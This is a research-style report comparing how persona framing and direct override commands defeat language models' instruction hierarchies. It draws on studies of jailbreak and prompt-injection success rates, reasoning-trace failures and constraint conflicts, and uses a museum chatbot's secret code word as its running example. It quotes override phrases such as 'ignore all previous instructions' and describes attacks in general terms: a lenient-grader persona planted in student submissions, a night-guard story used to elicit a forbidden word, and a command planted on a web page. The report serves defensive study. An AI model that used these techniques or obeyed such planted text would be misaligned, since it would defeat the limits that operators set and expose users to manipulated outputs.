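# Why persona framing and direct override commands defeat instruction hierarchies in different ways

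## Instruction hierarchies and two ways of getting past them

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that a language model learns in training and uses to decide which instructions to follow when they conflict. The business that deploys a chatbot outranks the user, and the user outranks a web page that the chatbot reads. This ranking lets a business set limits on a product that strangers will use. It also lets the chatbot work with untrusted text without following instructions in it.

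Override commands and persona framing are two of the oldest ways past such limits. An override command is text that openly tells the model to disregard or replace earlier or higher-ranking instructions. Persona framing changes the model's character or apparent task without contesting which instructions take priority. It asks the model to speak as a character, or to answer inside a story, game or simulation, so that a restricted request appears to be part of the performance. If the two methods exploit different weaknesses, a defense against one may not stop the other.

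### One stream of tokens

A chat window shows each speaker in a separate bubble, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the operator's instructions, the user's questions, the model's own earlier replies and the text of any page it has fetched. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the surrounding software holds the conversation as separate messages, then joins them, using special tokens to show where each type of message belongs. These markers, called role tags, label stretches of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output.

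Their example comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The system message describes the model as a coding agent sharing a workspace with a user. The user asks it to run a project's tests. The model outputs the command to run them, the tool output shows a failed test, and the model then writes a message about the failure.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses five roles for messages. "System" covers messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" those from whoever built the application, "user" those from end users, "assistant" the model's own output, and "tool" the output of programs such as a search or a piece of code. The application, not the model, sets each message's role. Roles are useful for security because users can type anything but cannot choose the role their text is given. However, a role does not always identify who wrote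 a message, since developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and the user role is also a catch-all for data.

Other companies divide messages differently. Anthropic's interface returns tool results as blocks inside user messages, while Google's has separate items for them. He and colleagues reduce these arrangements to three levels, with system and developer instructions at the top, user content below them, and tool content at the bottom. The term "system prompt" usually refers to the top-level standing instructions that the operator, the business deploying the model, places before the conversation. OpenAI calls an operator's system prompt a developer message.

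A tag also indicates how the model should treat the text that follows. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended treatment for each type. User text is external, possibly hostile, and needs a response. Assistant text is the model's own output. Models that reason before answering have another tag for their reasoning, which they should trust and act on. Tool text is external content that the model should use but never obey.

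The tags and their ranking are conventions. In a standard model the tags are more tokens, and any earlier token can influence what the model writes next, whatever its tag. The model follows the ranking only to the extent that training has taught it to, through methods such as the one Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024.

### Who outranks whom

OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every section of the Model Spec and every message in a conversation. The levels, from highest to lowest, are as follows.

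| Level | Where its instructions come from | Standing in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and the detailed policies within it | No message can override them |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a system message | Yield only to root |
| Developer | The application's builder, plus some defaults in the Spec | Yield to root and system |
| User | The end user, plus some defaults in the Spec | Yield to everything above |
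| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Yield even to an implied wish of the user or developer |
| None | Tool output, the model's own messages, quoted text, images and files | Carry no instructions unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

To apply this order, a model has to gather every instruction that might be relevant to the request. It then has to discard any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes.

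Under the rule about later messages, the model should obey an override command such as "forget what I said about keeping it short", because the user is replacing their own instruction. Persona requests are just as ordinary. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside a guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* contrasts a user who asks for a roast with one who asks for help making a bomb. The roast request generally overrides a low-ranking policy against abuse, while a hard safety boundary blocks the bomb request. The legitimacy of an override command or a persona request therefore depends on the rank of the rule it would displace.

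OpenAI's written rules cover both attacks in a single passage and treat them as the same offence. Lower-ranking content should not influence how the model interprets higher-ranking principles, whether that content is a command to ignore instructions, a moral plea, a logical argument, or an attempt to confuse the model into adopting a different persona. In one worked example, a developer has instructed a maths tutor to give only hints. When a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the correct reply offers another hint. A car dealer's chatbot likewise declines to sell a car for a dollar. Even a system message announcing a special testing mode cannot suspend root-level rules, since it ranks below them.

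These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI published a revision on October 29, 2026, which, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the guidance around five values. The revision keeps the same ranking, although Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists an "updated chain of command" among the changes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. However, one rule, the duty to control the side effects of actions, dropped all the way from root to user level.

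Anthropic ranks parties more loosely. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) names the "principals" that its model Claude acts for and whose instructions it weighs: Anthropic, operators and end users. He et al. call this hierarchy "explicitly non-strict", meaning that a higher-ranked party gets more weight but its rank alone doesn't settle every conflict. They see the same principle behind both companies' schemes, that the source of a text limits how far it may direct the model.

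OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals set out there.

### Where the two attacks came from

Override commands entered the research literature in 2022, when Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They attacked applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 by entering commands in place of ordinary user input. Some commands were meant to make the application abandon its task and print something else, which they called goal hijacking, and others to make it print its own hidden instructions, which they called prompt leaking. GPT-3 had no role tags, so the developer's instructions and the user's text formed one passage, with little besides wording and position to distinguish them.

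These attacks are a form of prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from a low-ranking source as if it came from a higher-ranking one. Ye and colleagues distinguish two channels for prompt injection. In the first, a user's message may imitate a system prompt or fake a history in which the assistant has already complied. In the second, an agent, a model that acts through tools, may read a web page or file that contains a fabricated user command.

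Persona framing became famous through the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which ChatGPT users began sharing online in December 2022 and kept rewriting through 2023. These prompts asked the chatbot to speak as a character free of its usual restrictions. They were jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A jailbreak doesn't have to impersonate anyone higher in the instruction hierarchy, so many jailbreaks are not prompt injections.

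DAN prompts combined the two methods from the start. They gave the model a character and declared that the character need not follow the rules, which is close to an override command. Many real attacks since then have also combined the two, often with other devices. A researcher who wants to know what each method does has to build or select prompts that use only one.

### The museum guide

A museum's chatbot guide can illustrate the difference between the two methods. Its system prompt tells it to help visitors with the collection and never to reveal a certain code word, which is the answer to a children's treasure hunt.

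One visitor tells the guide to disregard that rule and give the code word. Another asks for a short scene in which a night guard, locking up the galleries, says the code word to a colleague. If the guide complies with either request, the word appears on the screen and the treasure hunt is spoiled. Both requests arrive under the user tag and conflict with an instruction from the operator, so under OpenAI's ordering both should fail.

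The override request mentions the rule and asks the guide to set it aside, so the wording alone reveals the conflict between one party's instruction and another's. The night-guard request doesn't mention the rule, and it looks like any other request for a story, which a museum guide might reasonably write dozens of times a day. To find the conflict, the model has to work out what the finished scene would contain and compare that with what the museum has forbidden. A visitor who had heard of the code word, but not of the ban, could send the same request in good faith.

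*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) comes close to this set-up. In one family of its tests, the system prompt prohibits a particular word, and the user either asks the model outright to say it or makes a request that would naturally bring it out, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the forbidden word is "example". The indirect requests involve no characters or stories, so they do not measure persona framing, but they do isolate one feature of the night-guard scene, a conflict with the system prompt that the user never states.

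The benchmark also varies how firmly the system prompt states the rule. The plainest version gives only the rule. A stronger version adds, among other things, an instruction to ignore override attempts, and the strictest adds a scripted refusal. McCauley and colleagues did not pair the strictest version with the indirect requests, because the script is for refusing direct attempts to break the rule and an indirect request is not one. The museum would have the same problem if it added a line to its system prompt about refusing anyone who asks the guide to ignore its instructions. That line would directly cover the override request but, on its face, not the night guard.

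A third route works even when the visitor is honest. Suppose someone has planted a line on a web page telling any chatbot that reads it to print the museum's code word, and the guide fetches that page to check the opening hours. The command then arrives as tool output, which has no authority.

### An operator's rule and a trained policy

The rule to withhold the code word comes from the operator. It is a sentence in the system prompt that applies to one deployment, and the museum can change it at any time. The word itself is harmless, so the model's only reason to withhold it is that someone with the authority to do so told it to.

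Attacks can also target a safety policy trained into the model. A model that declines to help build a weapon will normally do so even without a system prompt, because the refusal comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In OpenAI's scheme, such prohibitions sit mostly at root level, while the museum's rule sits at developer level. An override command against a trained policy is an instruction to disregard something that may not appear anywhere in the token stream. Persona framing faces a different obstacle because the dangerous subject matter, which the night-guard scene lacks, remains visible inside the story and can itself prompt a refusal.

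Researchers have studied some of these combinations more than others. Studies of override commands mostly test operators' rules or tool output. IH-BENCHMARK, a typical example, has 2,323 scenarios in which either a system instruction conflicts with a user's request or text returned by a tool conflicts with a user's task, plus 365 controls without a conflict. Studies of personas mostly test trained policies, using collections of harmful requests such as StrongREJECT, a widely used set of 313.

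This means that comparing success rates across studies can mislead. If personas succeed more often in one study than commands do in another, the persona may be the stronger attack, or the trained policy may be the weaker target. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that tests both attacks against both targets, with the same models and scoring.

### Counting successes and looking inside the model

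Attacks are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which a stated judge finds that the model did what the attacker wanted. If the night-guard request produces the code word in 30 conversations out of 100, its ASR is 30%. The judge in this case can be a short program that searches the reply for the word. For harmful requests, a human or another language model has to decide whether the reply contains real help. A reply that does is called harmful compliance. This test is stricter than checking that the model didn't refuse, because a model can agree to a request and then write something useless.

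Small scoring choices and the number of attempts both affect the results. IH-BENCHMARK reports the share of tests a model passes, so a higher score is better for the defender. Under its strictest system prompts, a model that withholds the forbidden word but refuses in its own words still fails, because a pass also requires the scripted reply. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each try therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries.

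Success rates show what a model did but not why. To find out why, researchers examine hidden states, which are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer produces for every token as the model processes its input. Each vector represents a token in its context and may encode grammar, topic, tone or the apparent speaker.

A linear probe reads one such property out of the vector. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each label and converts the totals into probabilities. Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to read who a model represents as speaking. They were studying role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as coming from a source other than the one its role tag indicates. In ordinary conversations, user text has a user tag and also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the sound instead of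 the tag. To avoid this, they took passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each one in five different role tags. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could only use the tag's effect on the hidden states to predict the right label. For any token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, the finished probe gives a probability such as P(user | *h*ₜ).

A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states without showing that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a scaled vector to the hidden state, changing *h* to *h* + α*v*, and checking whether behaviour changes. The scalar α sets the strength. A common way to get *v* is to average the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. In the museum, a researcher might compute this difference between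 operator text and visitor text, add it to the hidden states at the tokens of a visitor's request, and count how often the guide then reveals the code word. An increase would be evidence that the direction affects obedience, provided the guide still answers ordinary questions normally, since a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a model's output.

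## Measured success rates of the two attacks

Three studies have tested both attacks on the same models, and persona framing succeeded more often in each. Its success rate was higher by about three percentage points in one study and 65 in another. The studies differed in the attacker's goal, the rule the attack had to overcome and how the researchers scored the replies, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

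### Both attacks on the same models

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Sapienza University of Rome in which 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The researchers divided nine tasks among the students. Some tasks involved eliciting behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent, such as biased statements or information that could cause physical harm. Others involved breaking rules the researchers had written into the system prompt, including a rule against disclosing a hidden word much like the museum's.

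The students produced 1,364 dialogues, with about three attacking prompts in each, and 185 of the dialogues (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques in every dialogue by hand. The results for the relevant families of techniques are below.

| Technique family | Dialogues | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict, including commands to ignore earlier instructions | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
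| Privilege claims, such as announcing an administrator mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Plain request, no technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation clearly succeeded more often than plain requests, but its 3.2-point lead over goal conflict could be chance. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about 3.7 points. The true margin is probably larger, because this calculation assumes independent dialogues and each student contributed 28 on average.

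The families also overlap. The study applied 2,457 labels across its nine categories, or 1.8 per dialogue. If a student gave the model a character and also told it to ignore its instructions, the dialogue counted in both families, and a success raised both rates. The goal-conflict family also includes several other techniques, such as dictating the opening words of the reply, which worked in 31.1% of the dialogues that used it. In the persona family, 240 of the 331 role-play labels were for a variant in which the character is itself an AI, often one without restrictions. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which fall into both families, succeeded 7 times out of 22.

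Students also chose their own techniques. One task, bypassing an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, had a success rate of 48%, so any technique that students favoured for that task would seem effective.

The industry consortium MLCommons removed that choice by using a fixed set of requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (October 2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Each attempt was a single message with no earlier conversation. The benchmark covers only trained safety policies, not rules set by an operator.

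The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The plain-request rate is fairly high because the researchers kept only requests that at least two of twelve screening models answered unsafely. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate of any category, at 35.7%. Wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, came next at 32.8%. Direct override was one of four categories with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. That is about one to four percentage points above the overall rate for plain requests, compared with about 25 points for role-play and template attacks.

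Those averages combine models with very different results. The three smallest lost about 21 points of safety under attack, while three of the five large ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these three recognised and refused the jailbreaks, failed to follow the rewritten prompts, or gave replies that the judge misread. They are also withholding each model's results by attack type until they can report margins of error, so the published figures do not show whether the large models resisted personas and commands equally well.

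*How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on an operator's rule. Six models used a fixed marking scheme to give incorrect student programs a mark out of 100, and the researchers planted text in the submissions to raise that mark. Text that gave the grader a lenient persona succeeded 88.1% of the time on average, while a command to ignore previous instructions succeeded 23.0% of the time.

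Across the six models, results for the override command were a poor guide to results for the lenient persona. The command succeeded least often against GPT-4.1 Mini, at 7.4%, but the persona succeeded most often against it, at 97.5%. Llama 3.2 gave in to the command far more often than any other model, at 49.2%, yet its persona rate of 91.0% was near the middle. Six models are too few to establish a pattern.

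### What the judges counted

The MLCommons judge is a set of language models that first checks for a refusal, then scores the reply on how much usable help it gives and how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable. For most hazards, a top score on either scale makes the response unsafe. This standard is broader than harmful compliance, and it may flag persona replies in particular, since a character's approval of a crime can make a reply unsafe even if it gives no useful help.

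The judge also makes mistakes. Measured against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. If those error rates held for every kind of reply, and *u* were the true share of unsafe responses, the measured share would be

0.836*u* + 0.379(1 − *u*),

which can never fall below 37.9%. Even a model that refused everything would appear to fail more than a third of the time. The measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must be far more accurate on some replies than on others.

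Clear refusals are presumably easy to judge. Maple and colleagues report that encoded, transformed and narrative replies are harder for both automated judges and trained people. Role-play tends to produce narrative replies, so false alarms may account for some of its 20-point lead over direct override. The number of false alarms for role-play can't be worked out, because the error rate pools all the attacks. The human labels are also limited, because nine reviewers agreed closely on an initial 40 replies but one person labelled the other 819.

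Sahoo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing numbers. They counted an attack as successful if the mark exceeded the correct one by more than 15%. However, a lenient model can give such a mark without being attacked, and this seems to have happened often. Ten of the 17 techniques had success rates between 21% and 27%, yet their average effects on marks ranged from a 6.3-point drop to a 0.6-point rise. The override command was one of these ten, and it left marks an average of 3.4 points below the correct level. Most of its 23.0% success rate may therefore be ordinary marking error, although two models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, did give somewhat inflated marks under it.

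The lenient persona raised marks by 50.9 points on average, and no plausible amount of marking error explains that.

Giarrusso and colleagues do not give a common test of success for their nine tasks. The family rates combine results that are easy to check, such as whether a hidden word has appeared, with results that require judgement, such as whether a reply shows gender bias.

### One label, many personas

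The 88.1% success rate is for one persona. Sahoo and colleagues tried two others, and neither did better than the override command. Asking the grader to simulate an unconstrained judge succeeded 23.0% of the time, and combining a persona with step-by-step reasoning succeeded 21.7%. The gap between the best and worst personas in the study was at least as wide as the gap between the best persona and the command.

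The successful character, a lenient grader, differs from the others because its description already includes the result the attacker wants, which is high marks. In the museum, the equivalent would be a guide who loves to help children finish treasure hunts. The night guard locking up the galleries has no such leaning, so the success rate for one of these characters would be little help in predicting the other's.

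The MLCommons categories are also narrow. The benchmark has twelve attacks for eight categories, so a category's figure may rest on a single technique. For each attack, the researchers first tested the documented variants on three models and kept those that succeeded most often. The 35.7% and 12.0–14.9% are therefore success rates for strong examples of each type, not for a typical persona or command, which makes them useful to a defender who expects a determined attacker.

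Headline rates from separate studies are even less comparable. *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, May 2025) reports an 89.6% success rate for role-play, about six times the Sapienza rate for nominally the same family of attack. Pathade gathered more than 1,400 prompts from jailbreak repositories, online forums and earlier research collections, where people mostly post jailbreaks that worked. The targets were GPT-4, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna, all now several generations old. The scoring combined a keyword search, a GPT model's assessment of how harmful the reply was, and a measure of how little the reply resembled a standard refusal, so a useless answer could earn some credit for not resembling a refusal.

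Every attack category scored high under those conditions. Encoding tricks reached 76.2%, and even the weakest category, attacks spread over several turns, reached 68.7%. The tests included no override category and no plain-request control. In the MLCommons benchmark, which used the same requests and judge for both attacks, personas were between 2.4 and 3 times as effective as direct override commands. Comparing the 89.6% with the MLCommons range for direct override would misleadingly put that ratio at six or seven.

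### Commands and false data in the same document

Comparing a different pair of studies would show a higher success rate for commands. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026) measured a 47.7% success rate for override commands, three times the Sapienza rate for impersonation. The researchers had five models write industrial paperwork such as maintenance orders, quality-control reports and customs classifications. They either hid an attack in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt, then used a program to search the output for text showing that the attack had worked.

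Override commands had the lowest overall success rate of five payload types. They succeeded in 36% of trials on customs forms and 58% on maintenance orders, with the other four tasks in between. Payloads that replaced true information with false information succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task.

This experiment compared commands with false data. None of the payloads asked the model to play a character, so the results bear on personas only by analogy. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because the model is told only that some item is wrong and needs changing, which real users often ask for. The night-guard request also looks like ordinary work. But the two payloads had different goals as well. One had to make the model insert a foreign phrase and the other had to make it alter a value, which may be easier.

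The averages also depend heavily on which models were tested. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an override command but accepted falsified content in 45% of trials. GPT-4o obeyed override commands in 30% of trials and accepted falsified content in all of them. The 47.7% average for override commands therefore comes mainly from three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters each.

The same types of command also succeeded more often at the end of the prompt (58%) than inside a document (37%), a difference about as large as the one between role-play and direct override in the MLCommons benchmark. The user's own instructions would be at the end of the prompt, so a model might reasonably treat a command there as a last-minute change by the user.

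### Rates for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models now report much lower success rates, which they break down by channel more often than by technique. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results for attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override instructions from the system or developer, so about one in 10,000 succeeded. It withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, in which the malicious instructions arrive in third-party content, so about one in 500 succeeded.

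The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones against the older model and about 20 times as often against the newer one. Watson and colleagues instead found that text in the prompt succeeded more often than text in a document. But their appended text could pass for the user's own request, whereas in OpenAI's direct attacks the user's instructions conflict with those of someone with more authority.

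The 99.99% is for direct attacks, which OpenAI defines by what they try to achieve. Under that definition, GPT-Red could use a persona in a direct attack, so the figure is not a result for override commands as this report defines them. The system card's jailbreak tests have no persona category either. One set uses fixed prompts about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity, half of them written by an attacker that played no part in generating the training data. In another, an attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

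The number of attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, reported that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts.

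If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth try and come very close to 100% well before the 200th. The slow climb suggests that some attack scenarios broke the model quickly while others hardly ever did. The average rate for one attempt doesn't show this variation, because an attack that works occasionally in every scenario can have the same average as one that works reliably in a few.

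Anthropic has released newer models since then. In June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside testing company. Its current models date from November. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with two levels of protection, with Fable having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Fable's jailbreak rates in those subjects would therefore reflect the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on a model without added safeguards, so the two companies' figures could differ for that reason alone.

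*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini against instructions planted in untrusted data. It does not compare these instructions with personas, and it is too old to give a success rate for Google's current models.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A matched test could use the museum guide example. Both visitors would try to get the same code word from the same model under the same system prompt. They would send their requests under the user tag and get the same number of tries, and one program would search every reply for the word. A third visitor would simply ask for the word, to measure how often the guide reveals it without an attack. Any difference between the first two visitors' success rates would then come from the wording of their requests.

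One request of each type would not be enough, given how much the three grader personas differed. Researchers would need to test many commands and personas, written with equal effort and not preselected for success, and report the spread as well as the average. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one at Sapienza, they would need about 1,800 independent dialogues per attack.

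The researchers would then have to repeat the whole test with a trained safety policy in place of the museum's rule. Scoring both attacks consistently would be harder here, because the judge would have to score the usable help in a reply the same way whether it came as a list or as dialogue in a story. The researchers would also have to publish the judge's error rate for each type of attack separately.

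| Study | Goal | Rule attacked | Channel | Attempts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Differed by task | Operator's rules and trained policies | Chat | About three prompts, as students chose | No common test stated |
| Maple and colleagues | Same set of harmful requests | Trained policies | User's message | One message | Language models, with errors that may differ by attack |
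| Sahoo and colleagues | A higher mark | Operator's marking scheme | Student's submission | One marking | Comparison with the correct mark |
| Watson and colleagues | Differed by payload | Operator's task instructions | Document or prompt | One output | Search for marker text |
| Pathade | Differed by prompt | Trained policies | Chat | One or several turns | Mixed automated scoring |

Sahoo and colleagues come closest to a matched test. The main gaps in their study are that it doesn't measure success against each model's marks without an attack and that it samples too few personas. Maple and colleagues include a plain-request control, but their judge may treat the two attacks differently. The first study tests an operator's rule, the second tests trained policies, and they share no models. Persona framing beat direct override by 65 points in one study and about 20 in the other, and the available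 data are not enough to determine whether the rule, the models or the choice of persona caused the difference.

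## How models settle an open conflict between instructions

An override command may defeat a higher-ranking rule because the model loses track of the rule or misjudges which message ranks higher. The model may also correctly decide that the rule takes priority, but then write a response that breaks it.

### From conflict to response

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) treats these as failures at three successive steps. The model has to identify the instructions relevant to its reply, resolve any conflict between them by rank, and follow that decision in what it writes.

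Their formal version begins with a context *C*, which is the full sequence of messages the model has received. Each message *m* has a privilege level ℓ(*m*), and the levels run

system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool.

A message can carry an instruction, data or both, and the rest of the context determines which. Suppose someone emails the user to ask when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is only data. If the user has told the model to answer new emails, the same text carries an instruction to give the release date.

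Let *I*(*C*) be the set of all instructions in the context, each with the privilege level of its message. An instruction is active if no higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it:

*A*(*C*) = { *i* ∈ *I*(*C*) : no *j* ∈ *I*(*C*) with ℓ(*j*) ≻ ℓ(*i*) conflicts with *i* }.

The museum's system prompt contains two instructions, to help visitors with the collection and to withhold the code word. The visitor's override command adds two more, to disregard the ban and to give the word. Both of the visitor's instructions conflict with the ban, which ranks higher, so only the museum's instructions remain active. The word "disregard" has no special force because it doesn't change the privilege level of the visitor's message.

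Under the definition, two conflicting instructions at the same level both stay active, so a model also needs a rule for choosing between them, such as OpenAI's rule that the later instruction replaces the earlier one.

An override command against a higher-ranking rule can succeed only if the model makes a mistake at one of the three steps in applying the definition.

### Where reasoning models slip

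Kariyappa and Suh looked for the mistake in reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. They took tests from a benchmark, IHEval, in which a system message sets a rule and a user message contradicts it. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two messages. At each distance, they used 541 tests of rules about the form of the output and 1,860 security tests, such as attempts to extract the system prompt. A program checked each reply. When a reply broke the rule, a language model read the trace and assigned the failure to the earliest step that went wrong.

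The models failed at different steps. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed on output rules by resolving the conflict wrongly. As the number of exchanges grew, it increasingly failed by not identifying the system's rule at all. Gemma-4-31B shifted the same way, though it broke far fewer rules. On the security tests, Qwen usually identified the relevant instructions but ranked them wrongly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly and then broke the rule in its reply.

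One failure of that last kind closely resembles the museum example. The system prompt contained an invented access code and told the model not to include it in a response. The user asked for a description of the system instructions in another form. The model noted in its trace that the code must not appear, but included it in the reply anyway. A museum guide would make the same mistake by naming the code word while refusing to reveal it, and some of Claude's refusals quoted the phrase they were meant to protect.

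A model can stop following a rule simply because the rule appeared much earlier in the conversation. In a separate demonstration, a system message told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. It often failed to apply the rule when replying to the user, even though it was almost always right when the researchers asked it whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction.

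Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a trace may not record everything that influenced the answer, which limits these diagnoses. The boundary between the identification and resolution steps is also uncertain, because their definitions treat a missed conflict as a resolution failure while the scoring rule in their appendix counts it as an identification failure.

### What decides when rank does not

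The clearest evidence that models often don't follow the higher-ranked instruction comes from tests of very simple rules. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or French, upper or lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. Each test put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message, and running both arrangements made 1,200 tests. The study also varied the wording of the system message and the amount of surrounding detail.

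| Model | Obeys a single constraint | Obeys the system's constraint in a conflict | Mentions the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 2.2% |

The models could follow each constraint alone, so the low figures in the middle column come from the conflict. Stating in the system message that the model must always follow the constraint helped some models, but the best result was only 63.8%, from GPT-4o on the simpler prompts. Even when Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the contradiction, it followed the user about half the time. GPT-4o almost never did so, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on explicit conflicts.

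Part of the outcome depended on what the constraints asked for. To measure this, the researchers put both constraints in the user message with no ranking and compared how often the model followed each:

bias = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two rates. The size of the bias often exceeded 0.5, which means that the model followed its preferred constraint more than three times as often as the other. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving a listed keyword out to putting it in. Others were peculiar to one model: Qwen favoured short texts and Llama-3.1-8B long ones. An override command that asks for something the model already tends to do therefore has an easier job than one that asks for the opposite.

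Position also matters. In these tests, the system's constraint always came first, and the user's came later, next to the task. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects by keeping each instruction's text fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without reasoning, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

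When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the first took precedence 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. A visitor's message is separate from the operator's and comes after it, so in many models it has an advantage that doesn't depend on its wording.

The system tag often failed to make up for this. When an operator's line at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, every model tested followed the operator's line less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message that only labelled it as the operator's, by 6 to 49 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which learned the ranking in training, followed the operator's line in most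 conflicts when they took one of the requested actions.

### Authority written into the text

Geng and colleagues tested ways other than labels to give text authority. They placed both constraints in a single user message and attributed them to sources of unequal standing. The figures below give the share of replies that followed the higher-standing source, among those that satisfied exactly one constraint.

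| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over a personal blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue had more effect on which instruction the models followed than the division between system and user did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social rankings from the large body of pretraining text, while role tags come later and influence them less.

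However, the cues were weaker than the comparison suggests. The researchers varied both the order of the constraints and which source each one came from, so a model that ignored the cue would score 50%. Against that baseline, Qwen barely responded to the chief executive, and Claude followed the intern's constraint about two times in three. Only the majority clearly swayed all three models in its favor. Much of the gap between the columns reflects how poorly the system message worked, and its position probably explains some of that.

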